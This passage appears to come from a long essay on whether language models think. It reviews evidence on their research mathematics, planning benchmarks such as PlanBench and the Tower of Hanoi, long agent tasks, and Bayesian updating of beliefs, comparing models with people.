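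Recent results in mathematics show that a model can have an ability and still succeed only rarely. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 as full solutions and another 27 per cent as solutions of special cases. The full solutions come to about 234, or 6 per cent of the problems posed. The claim that AI can do research mathematics, based on the 234, is compatible with the claim that it usually can't, based on the other 3,766.

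The number of problems a system has attempted is usually unknown. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures, so the public can't work out a success rate. Their test uses a set of 68 open conjectures of Paul Erdős, fixed in advance. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check the proof, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3 per cent, and four other systems solved none.

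Those zeros don't show that the other four lack the ability. A system with a 3 per cent chance of solving each problem would fail all 68 about one time in eight. After no successes in *n* independent attempts, one can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true success rate is below roughly 3/*n*, which here is a little over 4 per cent. This is why the template uses "no more than *q*" instead of "never". A score of 3 per cent on open problems also doesn't put a system behind people, because people have so far failed to solve those problems.

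The rate also depends on how many attempts count. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13 per cent of the problems in each of two runs. It didn't solve all the same problems both times, so its score rises to 17 per cent if a success in either run is enough. People who take an examination usually get one attempt.

### As of when

In November 2024 Epoch AI launched FrontierMath and found that none of six leading models could solve more than 2 per cent of the problems. Tao thought that AI might not solve the hardest of them for several years. When Epoch added Tier 4 the next July, a remark on its page of sample problems said that AI might not solve some of them for decades. In September 2026 henry reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent and that AI systems had by then solved every problem in the tier at least once, and Epoch declared the test saturated.

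The test changed in the meantime, but not enough to explain the rise. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that the June revision corrected 12 problems and removed 7. Even if all 19 had previously been impossible to get right, excluding them would have raised the 2025 score only from about 5 to about 8 per cent. The last problem to be solved is also relevant to the question of process. Its author, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, said that earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

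The claim that language models cannot produce new mathematics became false in the same period. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls the results that AI had achieved by July 2026, such as the one on Erdős's unit distance problem, an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research. One success refutes "cannot", and later failures don't restore it. A claim that models lack a capacity can therefore become false at any time, which makes it much riskier than a claim that they have one. Even professional test designers have been wrong in this way. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI to master a new game, but Astra's results contradicted this.

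To make a claim that later models won't disprove, a speaker has to argue from how models work, and such arguments sometimes succeed. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that a Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, can't solve many problems that take a sequence of steps if it has to answer at once. No later model of that type will change this result. But the limit is weaker when the model writes out intermediate steps, as most leading models now do, so the permanent claim applies to a kind of system that few people use for hard problems.

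### Mental words in the restatement

A careful speaker can specify the system, the people, the conditions, the rate and the date, because each can be looked up, measured or decided in advance. Being careful won't settle whether the process should count, so the speaker has to choose and state that choice. Even a complete statement may still contain the idea that the parties meant to avoid.

Suppose Paul says that models cannot reason because they don't *plan*, don't *know* when they are wrong and don't *monitor* what they are doing. These are all words for what minds do, and Marta can ask what each of them means. Block recounts an argument by the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach which suggests that her questions might never end. A definition of "want" by behaviour needs the words "know" and "believe", and the definitions of those words will need "want" again. For example, if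 wanting an ice cream is defined as a disposition to take one when offered, the definition must add that the person *knows* it is an ice cream and doesn't *believe* that taking it would frustrate a more important wish, such as not owing anyone a favour.

Functionalists reply by defining all the mental words together. Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism* that they require only the inputs and outputs to be described without mental terms. In the table for Turing's wheel, "position 2" is just the state in which the lamp is dark and from which the wheel moves to position 3 if the lever is off and stays put if it is on. That description mentions position 3, whose own description mentions position 1, but this circularity is harmless because the lever and the lamp connect the whole table to things anyone can see. But a table for wanting, knowing and believing would have to cover most of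 human psychology, and nobody has written one.

For a single test, the parties can stop defining terms much sooner, at the first description that both accept and that a stranger could use to mark the test. They might replace "knows when it is wrong" with "gives lower odds to its wrong answers than to its right ones". If Paul feels that this leaves out part of what he meant by "know", he can try to describe that part in the same way. Careful wording lets them stop wherever they agree to, but it can't guarantee that the final description captures what the original word meant.

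### People who lack the capacity

Suppose Marta and Paul fill every blank and run the test. They find that nearly all adults can learn a fact on Monday and use it on Thursday, and that no model can with its tools switched off. Some people with severe amnesia can't either, but they can still follow an argument and answer a question about it, and hardly anyone would say they don't think. The test would then have identified a real capacity that the models lack, but that capacity can't be what "think" referred to.

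The same check applies to other candidates. Some people with damage to the frontal lobes have great trouble planning a day's errands, people with global aphasia have lost almost all their language, and a few patients are unaware that one of their arms is paralysed. Cappelen and Dever use such variety to argue that a proposed requirement isn't necessary for having a mind. It can also serve as a narrower test of whether a restatement still describes the original disagreement. If Paul would say that a person without the capacity thinks, then by Chalmers's method the capacity was not, on its own, what he and Marta disagreed about.

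Some exceptions are only apparent. A person whom paralysis prevents from speaking or moving would score nothing on most tests, but Block argues that such a person keeps the capacity to act intelligently and loses only the disposition. He describes a disposition as a list of conditionals of the form "if input *i* occurs, output *o* follows". For a capacity, each conditional also includes an internal state: "if the system is in state *s* and input *i* occurs, output *o* follows". In people, *s* includes working muscles and suitable beliefs and desires. The paralysed person would answer if their muscles worked. Similarly, a chatbot that declines a question because of its training may still be able to answer it. Severe amnesia is different because changing the person's motives or muscles would not restore the lost ability.

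Paul might reply that "think" names a bundle of capacities. On this view, a person can lose any one of them and still think, while a system that lacks most of them does not think. Amnesia and aphasia don't refute this, since each patient keeps most of the bundle. But Paul then has to say which capacities are in the bundle and how many a thinker can lack, and he can't change that threshold when a new model acquires one of the missing capacities.

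## Planning ahead and revising a plan

Planning is an obvious candidate for Paul's bundle. He came close to naming it when he worried that a late change would break the seating plan. Engineers have also had a definition of "planning" since the early 1970s, when they began to write programs that choose sequences of actions.

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) defines a planning problem as a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, a rule for what each action does, a starting state and a goal. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, the facts that it makes true or false. The state that results from taking action *a* in state *s* is written γ(*s*, *a*). A plan is a sequence of actions *a*₁, *a*₂, … *a*ₙ that leads from the starting state *s*₀, through *s*₁ = γ(*s*₀,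 *a*₁), *s*₂ = γ(*s*₁, *a*₂) and so on, to a state in which the goal holds. Each action's preconditions must hold in the state where it is taken.

A person can produce such a sequence without planning, by copying it out of a book. A system plans if it represents states that have not occurred, uses those representations to choose its actions, and changes its choice when events differ from its forecast. Researchers can check whether a network represents such states by intervening on its internal activity, as in the test with Maxi's cupboard.

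### Six moves with three blocks

The standard exercise uses toy blocks on a table and one hand. The hand can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it, and can put it down on the table or on another uncovered block. Suppose A is on B, C stands alone, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

| Move | Arrangement afterwards | Goal conditions met (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A on B; C alone | 1 |
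| 1. Lift A off B | A in the hand; B and C on the table | 0 |
| 2. Put A on the table | All three on the table | 0 |
| 3. Lift B | B in the hand; A and C on the table | 0 |
| 4. Put B on C | B on C; A on the table | 1 |
| 5. Lift A | A in the hand; B on C | 1 |
| 6. Put A on B | A on B on C | 2 |

A starts in its goal position, and the first move takes it away. A system that always chose the move that immediately satisfied the most of the goal would never lift A, and would keep moving C forever. To determine that lifting A is worthwhile, the system has to take account of move 4 when choosing move 1.

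Suppose that after move 4 a child puts a fourth block, D, on top of A, so move 5 is no longer possible. A system that only follows its list will fail, while one that checks the table will move D and carry on. If the child instead puts A on B, the tower is finished and the system should stop.

Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, five in 501 and ten in nearly 59 million, but a person can build any of these arrangements the same way, by putting every block on the table and then stacking the towers from the bottom up. Someone who knows this method needs very little foresight, but still has to keep track of where the blocks are.

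### Blocks with disguised names

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University built the best-known planning test for language models, *PlanBench* (2022). Its main set has 600 problems about stacking three to five blocks. The model reads the rules and the problem in English and writes a plan, and a program checks each step. In 2023 GPT-4 solved about 34 per cent. The group also gave one problem each to 50 people, and 78 per cent produced a valid plan.

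The group then disguised the problems. "Mystery Blocksworld" keeps the same rules but uses misleading words, such as "attack" for picking up a block and "feast" for taking one off another. A second version uses random strings of letters. The disguise makes no difference to an ordinary planning program, which treats the names only as labels. GPT-4 solved 26 of the 600 problems with misleading names and 12 of those with random strings. The group concluded that GPT-4's successes with ordinary blocks had probably come from matching patterns in familiar text. GPT-4 also did not reliably do better on problems with shorter solutions, although it would be expected to if it worked forward through the moves.

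This was strong evidence about GPT-4 but weaker evidence that it differs from people, because the group tested people only on the plain version. Many adults would probably also struggle with the version where they had to feast on one object and attack another in the right order. A fair comparison would test people and models on both versions, as Mitchell and Lewis did with their rearranged alphabets.

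When Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati published *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* in September 2024, the best ordinary language model had scored 62.6 per cent on the plain blocks problems, and none had reached 5 per cent on the version with misleading names. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to write long working before it answers, scored 97.8 per cent on the plain version, 52.8 per cent with misleading names and 37.3 per cent with random strings. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), the group changed its description accordingly, calling the older models "approximate retrievers" and o1 an approximate reasoner.

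They still found serious weaknesses. The model o1-preview solved 24 per cent of 110 plain problems that had up to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 moves. The group also made 100 problems impossible by adding a condition that contradicted the rest of the goal. The model correctly labelled 27 of these as impossible and wrote a full but unworkable plan for 54.

These scores are now out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models without tools on 360 new problems in eight settings, including block stacking, lifts and deliveries. Some of the block problems had hundreds of blocks, compared with five in PlanBench. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 problems, GPT-5 solved 205, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from 2026, solved 245. The best specialised planning program, given half an hour per problem, solved 234. When random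 strings replaced every name, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's working to check whether it had recognised the disguised puzzles. It had in four of the eight settings, including one where it identified a well-known box-pushing puzzle from its structure alone. In the other four it never did, and there it solved 134 problems in disguise, compared with 141 with ordinary names. Recognising old puzzles therefore can't account for most of its success. On the block problems, its working often followed the recipe of putting every block on the table first, so its successes there are better evidence that it can keep track of a long sequence than that it looks ahead.

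Other models of 2026 are still sensitive to names. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on Mystery Blocksworld itself of 97.0 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and only 33.3 per cent for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's score is lower than o1-preview's two years earlier, so it may reflect how much working the model wrote rather than a lost ability. When GPT-5.4 instead translated each problem into a formal language and passed it to a planning program, it solved them all. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed the terms of the block problems a few at a time. The language model they tested produced valid plans for 67.5 per cent of the problems with ordinary names and 40 per cent when all the terms were renamed. It never refused a problem, but it proposed more illegal moves as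 more terms were renamed.

Reliance on familiar names was a fair description of every leading model in 2023. In 2026 it describes some models under some settings.

The difficulty with impossible problems may have lasted longer. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave models 1,040 questions about planning. Some were about a single step, such as whether the hand can lift B now. Others were about everything that might follow, such as whether any sequence of moves leads to a certain arrangement, or what every successful plan must pass through (in the three-block problem, every plan must at some point leave B uncovered). The pattern of right answers best fitted the assumption that each answer depends on two abilities whose chances of success multiply, so that strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. Larger models and longer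 working clearly improved judgments of single steps but hardly improved judgments of what is reachable.

These models were all small by the standards of 2026, so the result may not hold for the leading ones. Huang and colleagues also found that a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity distinguished valid answers from invalid ones 66 per cent of the time, while the model's own verdicts were right 50 per cent of the time. Some of the failures therefore occurred because the model did not use information that its network contained.

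### The Tower of Hanoi and its length

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave the sceptics a more famous result. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) used four puzzles, each of which could be made larger step by step, to test models that write out their working. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed as the puzzles grew, reaching zero by about ten discs. According to Barenholtz, in *LLMs are Doing What We Do. Maybe That's A Problem. Maybe not*, they also wrote less working on the hardest puzzles.

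In a comment on the Apple paper, Lawsen (2025) objected that some of the tests were unfair. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so fifteen discs take 32,767. At roughly ten tokens a move, that is over 300,000 tokens, and the models could write only about 64,000. In another puzzle, the player must ferry pairs of people across a river under rules about who may be left with whom. It has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the researchers marked the models wrong for not finding one. Lawsen also asked models for a short program that prints the moves for fifteen discs, and the programs they wrote were correct.

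The objection about the river puzzle is decisive for those cases. The objection about length explains only some of the failures, because the models also failed with ten discs, which need about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit. The short program is weak evidence either way, since textbooks have printed it for decades and a model could reproduce it without planning anything.

Two of Apple's own findings suggest what went wrong. When the prompt included the solution procedure, the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They no longer had to work out the moves, so they must have been failing to carry out a long procedure without a mistake. Also, a model that nearly always solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, failed a river crossing puzzle that takes 11. The Tower of Hanoi appears in print much more often, which suggests that the difference came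 from familiarity rather than the length of the plan.

People also have trouble with long procedures. Barenholtz points out that people take shortcuts in long chains of reasoning and solve puzzles like these with pen and paper or by picturing the pieces. Few adults could recite 1,023 moves without a mistake. Showing that models lose their place where people do not would require a comparison with people who have to write every move in one pass, and Apple did not make one.

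Later models also complete many more steps before they lose track of a plan. La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini, a small model, solved 73 per cent of a range of Tower of Hanoi puzzles by itself. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 produced a valid plan for operating a lift that had 1,729 steps, more than a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi requires. Models still fail to carry out some long plans. La Malfa and colleagues also used box-pushing puzzles with corridors 90 to 100 squares long, where extra length adds steps but hardly any choices. GPT-5 solved 34 per cent of these and Gemini 3 Flash solved 76 per cent.

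### The rhyme before the line

None of these tests checks for the representation of a future state that the definition requires. A model that writes one token at a time might never form one, but *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it writes rhyming couplets. The Anthropic researchers who ran the study had expected roughly the opposite.

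Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". The researchers traced patterns of activity in the network that correspond to particular words. The patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. To check whether this was a coincidence, the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", and the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted the pattern for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green" and made sense, though it no longer rhymed. Across 25 poems, inserting a word's pattern this way made the model end the line with that word about 70 per cent of the time.

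The earlier words of the line changed too, because they had to lead up to the new ending. So the network represented a state that did not yet exist, and that representation helped select the actions that led to it. This meets two of the three conditions in the definition, in a model that was not among the strongest even when the study appeared. At least in this case, a next-token predictor looked past the next token. But the plan was only about one line long, and nothing interfered with it while the model carried it out.

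### Taxi routes and detours

Revising a plan requires a world model, an internal representation of how a situation changes that can be used to predict the results of actions, including actions that were not in the plan. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested for a world model by training networks of the same type as language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. A network received a start and a destination and wrote the turns. Its routes were almost always legal and ended in the right place.

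The researchers then tested whether the network had anything equivalent to a street map. If two different routes bring a taxi to the same corner, the legal turns from there are the same, so a network that keeps track of its position should allow the same continuations after both, but this one often didn't. When the researchers drew the map that best fitted the network's directions, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass over others.

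The faults made little difference until detours forced the taxi off its route. With detours in about 1 per cent of places, the success rate fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 67 per cent. A cab driver who knows the city would go round the block, but a visitor reading directions off a sheet would fail as the network did, for a similar reason.

This is the clearest demonstration that a system can produce excellent plans yet lack what it needs to revise them, so a high score on undisturbed problems can mislead. It does not show that language models in general have this fault, because the networks were small and trained only on taxi rides. Another network, which Vafa and colleagues trained on random wandering instead of sensible routes, coped with detours far better, presumably because its data included many odd positions and ways out of them. A network's ability to revise a plan therefore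 depends partly on whether its training included things going wrong. Developers now train agents on tasks in which the agents' own mistakes have consequences. An agent that can run programs can also build an explicit simulation, as GPT-6 Astra did with the moving guards in ARC-AGI-3, though those games also require learning an unfamiliar environment, which is a separate capacity.

The program around a model can also prevent revision. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) contrasts people, who change their intermediate goals and methods as they go, with agents whose programs fix in advance how to divide up a task. The paper introduces an agent in which the model decides how to divide each task and can divide the parts again. Using the same models, this agent did 24.8 per cent better on average than the best fixed program tested. Some of the rigidity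 that people notice in agents therefore comes from the program rather than the model.

### Jobs that take hours

A puzzle lists its actions and rules, but in ordinary life a planner has to know which actions are available and what they do. Valmeekam and colleagues (2023) distinguished this knowledge from the ability to order the actions so that no step spoils another. They argued that most examples of language models "planning" a wedding or a dinner tested only the knowledge, because the steps hardly interfere with each other and the person reading the plan forgives its gaps.

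Long jobs with a checkable result are harder to complete with knowledge alone, because mistakes accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never repairs an error, it will finish a 100-step job only 37 per cent of the time. If it notices and repairs nine errors in ten, it will finish about 90 per cent of the time. Success on long jobs is therefore indirect evidence that an agent can revise.

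OpenAI's latest estimates of how often its agents complete tasks given by its own researchers are in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

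The agents do worse on longer tasks, as one would expect if planning were the difficulty, but the kind of work matters more than the length. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Difficulty with planning could explain this gap, since a change to one part of such code can break another, but so could a lack of specialised knowledge. The success rates alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

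*Research acceleration*, an earlier OpenAI report from September 2026, found that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. If a person keeps pointing out flaws until a plan works, the person may be doing the planning, a situation Valmeekam and colleagues compare to Clever Hans. The September report also says that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and that people still set the research priorities. But this reflects what researchers choose to hand over, and a company might keep such decisions for people even if its agents made them well.

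The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on freelance projects from outside the AI industry, in fields such as design, architecture and video. Clients had already paid professionals to do these projects. An agent receives the same brief and files as the professional, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

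An agent that knew a great deal but could not order its steps or fix its errors would be unlikely to satisfy a client on two projects in five, so the rise is good evidence that agents now plan work that would take a person many hours. The remaining failures are much weaker evidence of what agents lack. Mazeika and colleagues found that nearly half of the 2025 failures involved poor-quality work and more than a third involved incomplete work, while others involved damaged files. Poor planning may explain an unfinished project, but it probably doesn't explain an ugly logo. Results also depend on how the work is scored. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program runs fixed checks on it.

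The comparison group is also demanding. Most adults could not produce an architectural drawing or an animated advertisement, so an ordinary person would do worse than Fable 5.2 on these projects. To isolate planning, someone would have to choose jobs that ordinary adults know how to do, give people and agents the same tools, and change a requirement halfway through, as Marta does when she adds her thirteenth condition. The score would be the share of cases in which the person or agent changed everything the new requirement affected and nothing else.

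Until someone runs that test on a large scale, a claim that language models cannot plan is false, and the claim that they plan worse than ordinary adults lacks support. The most that the evidence allows, in the form of the earlier template, is a narrower statement about professionals: *as of December 2026, professionals complete paid freelance projects to a standard that the best AI agent tested, working from the same brief and files, reaches on about 41 per cent of them, and weaker planning and revision may account for part of the gap.*

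## Revising beliefs in proportion to evidence

Marta's thirteenth condition arrived as an instruction, so nobody had to work out that the facts had changed. Often, though, someone has to infer a change from evidence. If the caterer stops answering messages, Marta has to judge how likely it is that the caterer has taken another booking for that day, and then decide whether to change her plans. Comparing people and language models on this ability requires saying what a belief would be in a machine and how much a given piece of evidence should change it.

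### What would count as a belief

Shanahan reserved the fullest sense of "belief" for systems that can update in light of evidence, but a system can only do this if it has some belief-like state to update. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for deciding whether an internal state of a model is belief-like. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the network because the usual ways of measuring human beliefs don't work on models. An economist can measure a person's beliefs by offering a choice between two bets, each paying a dollar if a different claim is true, but a model can't receive the dollar.

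The first standard is accuracy. On questions that the model ought to get right, the state should mostly match the facts. The second is coherence. A state that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. It should also mark a sentence the same way after rewording, for example from "the cup is to the right of the dog" to "the dog is to the left of the cup". The third is uniformity. The model must encode truth the same way across subjects, such as cities and numbers. The fourth is use. The model must rely on the state to produce its output. All four are matters of degree, and people do not meet them perfectly either.

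Researchers usually look for such states with a probe, a classifier like the one in the test with Maxi's cupboard, but trained to tell whether a sentence is true. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained highly accurate probes, but their sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences.

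Collin Burns and colleagues searched for coherence instead, but their method also broke down when negations changed the wording. Many properties other than truth are coherent in this sense, such as being believed by most Westerners. On uniformity, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern separating true from false statements about cities differed between positive and negative wordings. They also tested for use by altering the pattern and checking whether the model's answers got worse. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such interventions can provide evidence of use, but say nobody has a comprehensive test for it. They leave open whether models have any state that meets all four standards.

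A system can also keep its beliefs outside the network. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses agents that plan from stored notes of what they have observed. If such an agent believes that the caterer is free, the best candidate for that belief is a sentence in its notes saying so. On one popular theory, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. A note that guides the agent's actions in this way would count as a belief. Researchers can find the note without a probe, but a plain sentence records no degree of confidence, so it can't show whether a belief has changed by the right amount.

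### How far the evidence should move it

Suppose Marta puts the probability that the caterer has double-booked at 0.30. If the caterer has double-booked, the chance that she hears nothing by evening is 0.8, because the caterer will be avoiding her; otherwise, it is 0.2. Bayes's rule gives the new probability of a claim by dividing the chance that the claim is true and the evidence appears by the total chance that the evidence appears.

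| By evening | Double-booked | Not double-booked | Total chance | Probability of double-booking afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.24 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 0.63 |
| Reply | 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.70 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.06 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 0.10 |

Two checks follow from this, and neither needs a mental word. The first is that the order of the evidence should not change the final odds. Marta's starting odds that the caterer has double-booked are 3 to 7. Silence is four times as likely after a double-booking, so it raises the odds to 12 to 7. If the caterer also cashes her deposit, which is half as likely after a double-booking, the odds halve to 6 to 7, a probability of about 0.46. If she learns about the deposit first, the odds fall to 3 to 14, and the silence then raises them to 12 to 14, which equals 6 to 7. In real life the order can itself be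 informative, so researchers run this check on things like coin flips, where it can't be.

The second check is that the average of the possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, should equal the original probability. Here, 0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.10 comes to 0.30. If Marta knew in advance that she would be more worried by evening whatever happened, she should already be more worried. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

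Besides these two checks, a full test has to compare the size of each change with the change that Bayes's rule requires. With the two checks alone, a system that answered 0.30 whatever it heard would pass, and one that moved only to 0.40 after silence and 0.24 after a reply would still pass the second.

People often revise their beliefs by the wrong amount. In base-rate neglect, they pay too little attention to how likely something was before the evidence came in. If Marta's caterer were reliable enough that the starting probability of a double-booking was 0.01, an evening's silence would raise it only to about 0.04. Someone who neglects the base rate might answer 0.8, which is the chance of silence given a double-booking. So a model that departs from Bayes's rule doesn't necessarily lack anything that people have.

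### Continuing a list of coin flips

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied the second check to six models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one experiment, they gave a model 50 results from a coin that came up heads 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the time, and had it continue the list many times. The model generated the new results itself, so they contained no information about the coin, and the average share of heads should have stayed the same throughout the continuations. If it drifted, the model was changing its prediction in response to its own output.

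Over 25 further flips, most of the models stayed within the range of a program that followed Bayes's rule, although GPT-4 left it for two of the three coins. Over 100 flips, more of the models drifted out of that range. They did worse with a list of numbers scattered around an average, and all but GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed with a list of 80 patients that recorded who had a certain symptom and who had a disease.

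In an example from Falck and colleagues, a drug company halfway through a trial asks a model to fill in the remaining patients' results, to help it decide whether to stop early. If the model fails the check, its prediction for a patient can depend on which patients it fills in first, although the trial's design guarantees that the order is irrelevant. *Everything Is Prediction*, a 2026 review, reports that the order of the examples in the context does affect models' predictions.

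The experiment shows that these models did not follow Bayes's rule, but not that people would have done better. Falck and colleagues tested no people, and people who try to invent coin flips are known to switch between heads and tails too often. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) adds that researchers who see only samples of a model's output can't observe its actual probabilities, so they can't easily distinguish a change in those probabilities from a side effect of the sampling.

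GPT-4, the newest model, did worse on the coins than GPT-3.5, which did worse than the larger version of GPT-3. Falck and colleagues suggest that later training to follow instructions may have caused this. That would fit with *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), which tested only models without such training, from five families, and found that the larger and more capable ones followed the rule more closely.

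### Learning what a traveller wants

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google researchers, compared models with people and with Bayes's rule. The models acted as booking assistants for simulated travellers. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommended one of three flights, which differed in departure time, length, number of stops and price, and then learned which one the traveller preferred. It had to infer from these choices how much the traveller cared about each feature. After each round, the researchers tested it on 100 new sets of flights. A program that applied Bayes's rule across all 624 possible travellers showed the best that any assistant could do.

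| Assistant | Correct after one round (%) | Correct after five rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33 | 33 |
| Gemma 2, a small Google model | 37 | 37 |
| People | 39 | 47 |
| Gemma 2, trained on the travellers' true choices | 50 | 61 |
| Gemma 2, trained on the Bayesian program's guesses | 57 | 76 |
| The Bayesian program | 58 | 81 |

Before the extra training, Gemma did not improve over four further rounds, while people clearly did. This difference did not hold for every model, since people did slightly worse overall than the larger ones. Asking the models to reason step by step or giving them 30 rounds did not help much.

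Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight. This is almost the reverse of base-rate neglect, because the model relies on what is true of travellers in general and ignores the evidence about the particular traveller. When real people played the travellers, the untrained models did well from the start, presumably because most people like cheap flights, but their performance still didn't improve from round to round.

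The extra training used examples of the Bayesian program at work. Its early guesses were often wrong, yet the models learned more from them than from the right answers. Qiu and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that a model that copies educated guesses learns to stay uncertain while it has little evidence. The models also improved on tasks outside the training. Gemma's final score rose from 37 to 66 per cent on choosing hotels, and from 54 to 73 per cent on shopping for real products. So this type of network can learn to update, even though ordinary training had not taught Gemma to do it.

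These trained models have since provided a better test of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards than the early probes did. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) found that the Gemma model trained on the Bayesian program's guesses chose the same flight as the program 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the one trained on true choices. Shuffling the earlier rounds did not significantly change either model's results, so both passed the first check. When the model trained on the program's guesses disagreed with the program, it tended to favour the program's second choice over its third.

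Tsvilodub and colleagues used probes on the network's middle layers to recover an estimate of the traveller's preferences before and after the latest round. The estimate was close to the program's own. When they inserted a different estimate, the model's recommendations shifted, but only partly. Transferring estimates from the first model to the second made the second agree with the program more often, though still less often than the first did. The first model therefore has a state that is fairly accurate, changes properly with evidence and has some influence on what the model does. These results don't show whether the state is uniform, since it concerns only flights.

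### Updating with written working

None of the models in the flight study was a reasoning model. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested how much it helps models to write out their working. One of their tests, ProteinWorld, generates new fictional protein types, properties and experiments for each problem, so the answers can't have been in a model's training data. The model is given starting probabilities for the types, chooses experiments, and updates the probabilities after seeing the results. The researchers then compare its probabilities with those that Bayes's rule gives for the same results.

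Models that answered without first working through the problem generally broke the rule. Modern reasoning models matched it exactly on problems with an exact solution, and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could also run code, they came close on problems with no exact formula, which a statistician would solve by simulation. Very few adults could solve either kind of problem in their heads, and most couldn't do so with a computer.

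People also have trouble with a more basic requirement, keeping their probabilities consistent with one another at a single moment. Someone who gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative should be willing to pay $1.10 for a pair of bets that will return exactly $1. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared GPT-5 with 553 Americans who had judged, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, how likely each candidate was to win certain states. The people's probabilities for Biden and for Trump winning the same state should have added up to 1, but the total was off by 0.25 on average. GPT-5's almost always added up to 1. Two results together, such as Biden winning both Ohio and Michigan, can't be more likely than either result alone, but 58.5 per cent of the people's answers about such pairs were higher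 than their answer for at least one of the two results. The same was true of 18.8 per cent of GPT-5's answers.

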